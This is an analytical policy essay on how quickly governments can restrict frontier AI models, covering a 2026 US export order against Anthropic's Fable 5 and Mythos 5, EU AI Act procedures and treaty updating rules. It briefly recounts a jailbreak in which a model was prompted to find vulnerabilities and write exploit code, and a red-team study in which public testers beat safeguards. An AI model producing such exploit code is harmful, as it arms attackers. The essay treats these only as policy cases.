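In its last week in office, the Biden administration put the weights (trained parameters) of some AI models on the US export control list. The new entry (4E091, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*) covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's speculative estimate puts GPT-5 below that threshold, so the entry would not have covered it.

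The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issued the rule first and took public comments afterwards. The rule took effect on 13 January (Federal Register, 2025), but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officers to ignore it. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

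The government therefore dropped the first American control on model weights two days before most companies had to comply. But it never finished removing the rule. BIS sent a draft rule rescinding parts of it for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew the draft about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee (2026) noted that BIS still had not issued its promised replacement in July.

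In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release ending enforcement was itself a rule. Agencies must send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and BIS had never sent this one. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect, and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it because the government has five years to bring a case.

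### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations for cyber defense.

On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the new model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Anthropic received a formal order at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

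The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that a rule normally needs (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Even the American emergency procedure for drugs requires 30 days' notice. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

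Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a license. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. That seems to have been the intention. A US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realizing the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

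### What the government had to explain

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic wrote that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon possible and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

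Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Kimi K2.7, which could do both, came from the Chinese company Moonshot, so an American letter to Anthropic could not affect it.

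Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but outside cybersecurity experts made much the same point in an open letter to the administration. If they were right, the order removed a product from the market while the ability that prompted the order remained widely available.

The legal basis was also uncertain. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia and China, but his order covered foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a law that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology.

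Both apply to exports, and it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as one. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but BIS wrote in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology does not. The government's best counterargument is that a rival could distill the model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The Review finds that argument weak, since the export rules don't treat ordinary software as released technology just because someone could reverse-engineer it. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible. He also notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests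 that many lawmakers doubted existing law covered it.

Four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked whether he had skipped a required public notice, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later, sooner than a court can usually decide a case.

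### A review after the ban

Most of the review came after the restriction, whereas in a treaty listing it comes first. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests once the problem became apparent, but the detailed work happened over the next two and a half weeks. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and the National Security Agency judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more.

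On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of named organizations to use Mythos 5 again, writing that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). The department lifted the whole order on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

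The review led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic could probably have made this change with the model still online, but it might have taken longer without the pressure.

The June order was fast enough for a control on a named model to be useful. It began on the third day after release, so if it had stayed in place it would have covered about 94% of a typical seven-week lead:

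1 − 3/49 ≈ 94%

The government lifted the restriction after 18 days, so the actual figure was 18/49, or about 37%. It also worked only because neither model was open-weight.

### From one letter to a permanent system

The government explained why it lifted the restriction more fully than why it imposed it. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the 30 June letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with officials on future releases. The department reserved the right to restore the license requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

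OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, it released the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The general release followed on 9 July, after officials approved it. The restriction lasted 13 days and involved no legal order that a court could review.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June had explicitly ruled out using its "voluntary framework" for frontier models as a basis for mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic later that month made the framework voluntary in name only, because every developer now knew what a refusal could lead to. OpenAI's cooperation over GPT-5.6 is consistent with that argument, though the company may have had its own reasons. The Center accepts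 that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, but it objects to the secrecy, which would allow an administration to favor one company over its rivals without anyone finding out.

Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for its release. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still didn't know in mid-October which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders also can't measure how long a review under the framework takes or tell whether it has a deadline.

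Acting so quickly also caused problems for businesses and allies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile. An industry source told Axios for *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* adds that the government acted without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger, so other developers couldn't tell what would trigger the next order.

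Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law. It objected that applying the standard used in June to every company would halt new releases, because no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks.

### The European Union

Nudification apps use AI to make fake naked images of real people. An EU ban on these apps and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The EU added the ban to its AI Act, the general AI law it adopted in 2024, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus.

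The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), and the ban applied 128 days later:

250 days + 128 days = 378 days

The ban itself took somewhat less time because it was not in the Commission's original text. Around New Year 2026, users of the chatbot Grok filled the social network X with sexualized images of real people, and lawmakers added the ban during the negotiations that followed. Counted from that scandal, the ban took about eleven months, slightly longer than the UN took to list the nitazenes.

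The nudification ban moved quickly partly because the AI Act was already in place and an amendment to it was already under discussion. The Act's first bans applied in February 2025, about 45 months after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. It also helped that few people defended nudification and that the ban did not single out any frontier model. The ban prohibits a use, so it doesn't go out of date when a new model appears.

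The same amendment also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The first of these duties had been due on 2 August 2026, six days after the amendment took effect. As with the American export rule, the long gap between adoption and application gave opponents time to get the requirements changed before anyone had to comply.

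The EU also has a faster tool for frontier models. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, and the Commission must publish a list of such models. The list is the closest existing equivalent to a treaty list for AI, though it covers only the EU market. The developer of a listed model must test it for serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, but listing doesn't ban the model.

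The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the governments in the Council object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. A change could therefore bind developers three to six months after the Commission adopts it. Before adopting it, the Commission also needs time to draft it and consult national experts.

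The Commission appears never to have used this power. Its July 2025 guidelines for developers kept the original figure, even though DeepSeek-V3 had already matched GPT-4 while staying below it. The Commission can also add individual models below the threshold to the list, so changing the number is less urgent.

### The international level

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signers promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Paris Call is a political promise, so a signer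 that ignores it breaks no law.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave a speech calling on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). A Secretary-General can propose a framework but can't require states to negotiate one. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to pursue it for nearly all of that year.

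Neither initiative names a model, ability or computing threshold that states must control, or creates a procedure for nominating one. If governments did agree on a treaty by November 2027, they would still have to ratify it. The Stockholm Convention took effect three years after it was adopted, and its parties could not add chemicals to the original twelve until then.

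## Which procedures would shorten the lag, and at what cost?

A permanent decision-making body, fixed deadlines and a shorter opt-out period could cut a typical Stockholm listing from 65 months to about seven. That would still be slightly too slow for AI, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. Provisional control and automatic triggers could cut the lag to a few weeks, but governments would have to accept duties before an expert review had finished, or without any vote.

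### Cutting a 65-month lag step by step

If a government nominates a hazard under Stockholm rules in June of an odd-numbered year, the expert review takes 27 months, the wait for the COP takes 20, the depositary's notice takes 6, and the objection period takes 12. The total is 65 months (1,977 days), which is the Stockholm median. The table adds one remedy at a time, assuming that everyone meets the deadlines and no state objects.

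| Remedy added | Review | Wait for vote | Notice | Objection period | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 821 | 608 | 183 | 365 | 1,977 |
| Standing body that votes within 30 days | 821 | 30 | 183 | 365 | 1,399 |
| Fixed deadlines for review and notice | 90 | 30 | 7 | 365 | 492 |
| Majority vote with a 90-day opt-out | 90 | 30 | 7 | 90 | 217 |
| Provisional control | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
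| Automatic trigger | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 |

The 90-day review period comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the 90-day opt-out comes from CITES. For provisional control, a technical office has two weeks to check the nomination, and a small council then has two weeks to object, as the UN sanctions committee does. The full review continues while the temporary duties apply. The last row allows two weeks for a test, about the time METR needs for a single evaluation.

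The first three remedies remove 89% of the listing delay, leaving 217 days. That is still more than four times the seven-week lead of a typical top model, 95 days longer than the four-month open-weight delay, and four days longer than the high estimate of that delay, seven months. Provisional control after 28 days would be in force for 43% of a seven-week lead and would begin about three months before an open-weight model caught up. An automatic trigger would be in force for 69% of the lead, or all of it if the test took place before release.

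The trigger is only 13 days faster than provisional control, but it also works without a nomination. Not having to wait for one could matter more than any other time saving in the table, because states took 26 years to nominate the Novichok agents.

A shorter review saves time only if it lets the item reach an earlier COP. If the review took one year less and the COP still met every second spring, the vote would come after 23 months instead of 47. Taking a second year off the review would save nothing more, because the item would wait longer for the same meeting.

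Majority voting saves no time in this example because nobody objects. All 275 days in that row come from the shorter opt-out period. In a dispute, the vote matters much more. If a body meets every P months and has a chance q of reaching consensus each time, the average extra delay is

P × (1 − q)/q

If parties meet every 24 months and have a 50% chance of agreeing to a listing at each meeting, the expected delay after the first meeting is two years. With a 10% chance it is 18 years, close to the delay for chrysotile asbestos. Meeting more often would help less than this calculation implies, because a state that objects at one meeting will probably still object a month later.

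A deadline needs a rule for what happens if it passes without a decision. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change recommended by the Executive Council is approved if no member state objects in time. If unfinished proposals lapsed instead, opponents could block them just by delaying.

Automatic triggers depend on a measurement that governments trust. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recounts researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. A trigger based on such a test would therefore list some harmless models.

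Tests can also overstate how well safeguards work. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which testers with strong incentives tried to make an AI system produce harmful output. In 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

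Most proposals use training computation because it is easier to measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes infrastructure that would prevent any training run above a threshold, so officials would not need to decide on each model. The difficulty would then be keeping the threshold up to date.

### How proposed AI treaties would update their rules

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. It avoids this problem by having no threshold. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), its duties concern AI systems in general rather than the capabilities of general-purpose models, so joining it creates no duties specific to frontier models.

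Researchers have drafted stricter treaties. One of the most detailed appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Under this draft, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Existing models could receive at most 10²³ operations of further training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same figures.

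A technical body would propose changes to these limits. If waiting would create a security risk, its Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Other member states would have no vote, but they could raise concerns about another state's conduct. That state would have to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days. Unresolved disputes would go to the council, with no court or independent panel above it.

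An earlier version, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gave more states a say. Its *Article III* had the same 30-day rule but a council of fifteen, which had 24 hours to seek consensus and would then decide by majority. With a quorum of ten, six votes could be enough to confirm a stricter threshold. Exempting an activity from the training limits was harder because *Article IV* required two-thirds of the council.

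Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is easiest to modify when few parties have to consent. That holds as long as the United States and China agree. If they don't, an urgent limit expires after a month. A single member of the larger council could not block such a limit, but the council could outvote either country, and it is hard to imagine either accepting that.

An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds until they had created an agency to adjust them. Under the draft, the limits would have to come down as training became more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as the comparison of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 roughly suggests, then by the next annual review a cap of 10²⁴ operations would allow abilities that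 took 3 × 10²⁴ operations when the cap was set. That threefold increase would shrink to about 20% with reviews every two months, and to about 9% with reviews every 30 days.

Scholefield and colleagues would let national AI safety institutes set the threshold, decide how to calculate it, and add other measures. States would have to pause a model's development if the institutes judged its risk unacceptable. Technical staff can act faster than a conference of diplomats, but Scholefield and colleagues don't explain how the institutes would settle a disagreement. Finke focuses mainly on loosening the limits. The agreement would end after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for safe development or extended it by two more years.

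| Proposal | Who changes the limits | Vote | Speed | Appeal or way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Conference of states, later an agency | Not specified | At least one review a year | Negotiation between the states in dispute |
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | Director-General, then the United States and China | Both must approve | At once for 30 days | Complaint to the same two states; withdrawal after 12 months' notice |
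| Finke | New organization proposes, parties decide | Agreement of the parties | Within five years | Withdrawal after four months' notice |

Only the MIRI draft has an updating rule clearly faster than the open-weight delay. Its Article III does not specify whether the Director-General could reissue a change that had lapsed. If reissuing is allowed, one official could keep a limit in place for months without the council's approval.

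### What governments would give up

A state that expects to lose votes may decide not to join. Opt-outs make majority voting more acceptable, but for AI a single opt-out could make a listing ineffective. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China opted out of the 217-day listing in the worked example, a Chinese developer would probably have the listed ability before the listing bound any other state.

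MIRI would discourage states from leaving by requiring them to give a year's notice and, before they left, hand over their large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. Only members could own such chips, which is also the main incentive to join. Finke worries more that states given too little freedom might break the agreement, and suggests four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken about that long, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement started to build one. Four months is short by treaty standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

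National law can cancel out much of the time saved. If states took six months to carry out a provisional control, the time EU members have to apply a new drug ban, it would reach companies after about seven months instead of 28 days. To avoid this delay, governments would have to create the legal power in advance. The Commerce Department could act against Anthropic within hours because it already had a procedure for such orders. But a legislature that gives a treaty body this power gives up the chance to examine each rule before it applies.

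Mistakes would also take effect faster, and a veto can make them hard to undo. Under MIRI's draft, a threshold that both powers approved stays in place until both want to change it. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. It would also protect a limit that turned out to be pointless. Similarly, before 2011, a single committee member could keep a name on the UN sanctions list.

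### Is slow review a safeguard?

Governments don't yet know where to set the limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Only four name a threshold for training computation, and the level above which they would ban training ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If efficiency triples every year, that thousandfold gap equals more than six years of progress. Some of these numbers must be badly wrong for their purpose, and under a fast procedure, the number governments chose would become binding before they could find out whether it was wrong.

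A hasty ban can also stop useful work. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, selected partners were already using it to repair their own programs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations disclosed that June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. The timing is consistent with Mythos having found them but doesn't prove it. A provisional ban on the ability in April could have delayed this work, while a longer review would have given drafters time to write an exemption for defenders.

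MIRI's drafters want major amendments to be hard to pass, because overzealous officials might otherwise impose restrictions that do little good. They allow quick changes only to details, but the threshold is central to an agreement that halts most frontier training.

The usual reply is that a provisional entry can expire. A simple model shows how much that helps. Suppose an early control starts S days before the ordinary listing would, and a mistaken one lasts R days. A missing control does harm h per day, a mistaken one costs c per day, and p is the chance of a mistake. Acting early is worthwhile on average if

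(1 − p) × h × S > p × c × R

In the worked example, provisional control starts 189 days before the full listing. If the daily harm from leaving a correct entry uncontrolled (h) equals the daily harm from a mistaken entry (c), and mistaken entries last eleven years, as Yassin Kadi's sanctions listing did, early action does more good than harm only if fewer than about 4.5% of entries are mistakes. If mistaken entries instead lapse after 30 days and correct ones continue, early action does more good than harm even if 86% are mistakes.

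That assumes the council can tell a good entry from a bad one within a month. If a veto made every entry lapse after 30 days, S would also be 30, and early action would be worthwhile only if fewer than half the entries were mistakes. Officials might also renew temporary rules out of habit. The American emergency order on five sedatives ran for its full three years and then became permanent, which may mean it was justified or that nobody wanted to be responsible for ending it.

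A known end date creates its own problems. Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to lapse can prepare in advance to train larger models the day after, and that anyone who wants to influence the renewal knows when to lobby.

Expiry works better for closed models than for open-weight ones. If a provisional ban on a closed model turns out to be wrong, the company loses some sales and then restores access, as Anthropic did in July 2026. But if a justified ban on publishing a model's weights lapses for even a day, the developer can release them irreversibly. A treaty could let restrictions on access expire automatically but require an explicit decision before anyone publishes the weights. Mistaken restrictions would then mostly harm open-weight developers and the people who rely on their models.

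### A duty that needs no list

Governments could avoid listing individual models by requiring notice and testing before the release of any model above a threshold. The requirement would cover new models without a nomination, so the listing lag would be zero. Scholefield and colleagues propose a similar system, with audits at intervals during development and a pause if the risk is unacceptable.

Scher and colleagues would require approval before any training run above 10²² operations. The developer would submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Starting before training helps because a company can use a model internally, or have it stolen, long before release. But it gives foreign inspectors access to a company's most valuable secrets, and either government could hold up the other's developers. A duty that begins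 at release would be much easier to agree on.

The testing itself would take a lot of work. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google releases a record-setting model every 26 days, so two-week tests of those models alone would take up more than half of one team's time. The duty would also cover models that set no record and models from other developers. Testers could skip minor variants of a model they had already examined, but they would need a rule for what counts as minor.

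The threshold is again hard to set. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would miss Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the model scores 148 on the ECI, within two points of GPT-5. A threshold of 10²⁴ would include it, but Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025, many of which are now ordinary.

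Even with a well-chosen threshold, testers would need a list of the abilities to look for and the results that should block a release. Governments would also have to name the approved testers and any exempt uses. MIRI's draft has several lists of this kind, including one of permitted training techniques, and allows exemptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Officials would have to update all of these lists as AI changed.

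Under an ordinary treaty list, developers can release a new model freely until governments list it. If every release needs clearance instead, a new model waits until testers have finished, so developers have a reason to help them finish quickly. But when testers don't yet know what to look for, they may still pass a dangerous model and delay some harmless ones unnecessarily.

Governments would also need a way to restrict models that had already passed pre-release tests. Two days after Claude Fable 5 was released, Amazon reported that it had found a way around the model's safeguards. A duty to test before release would already have ended by then. To withdraw such a model in every country, a treaty body would still have to name it or describe what it can do.
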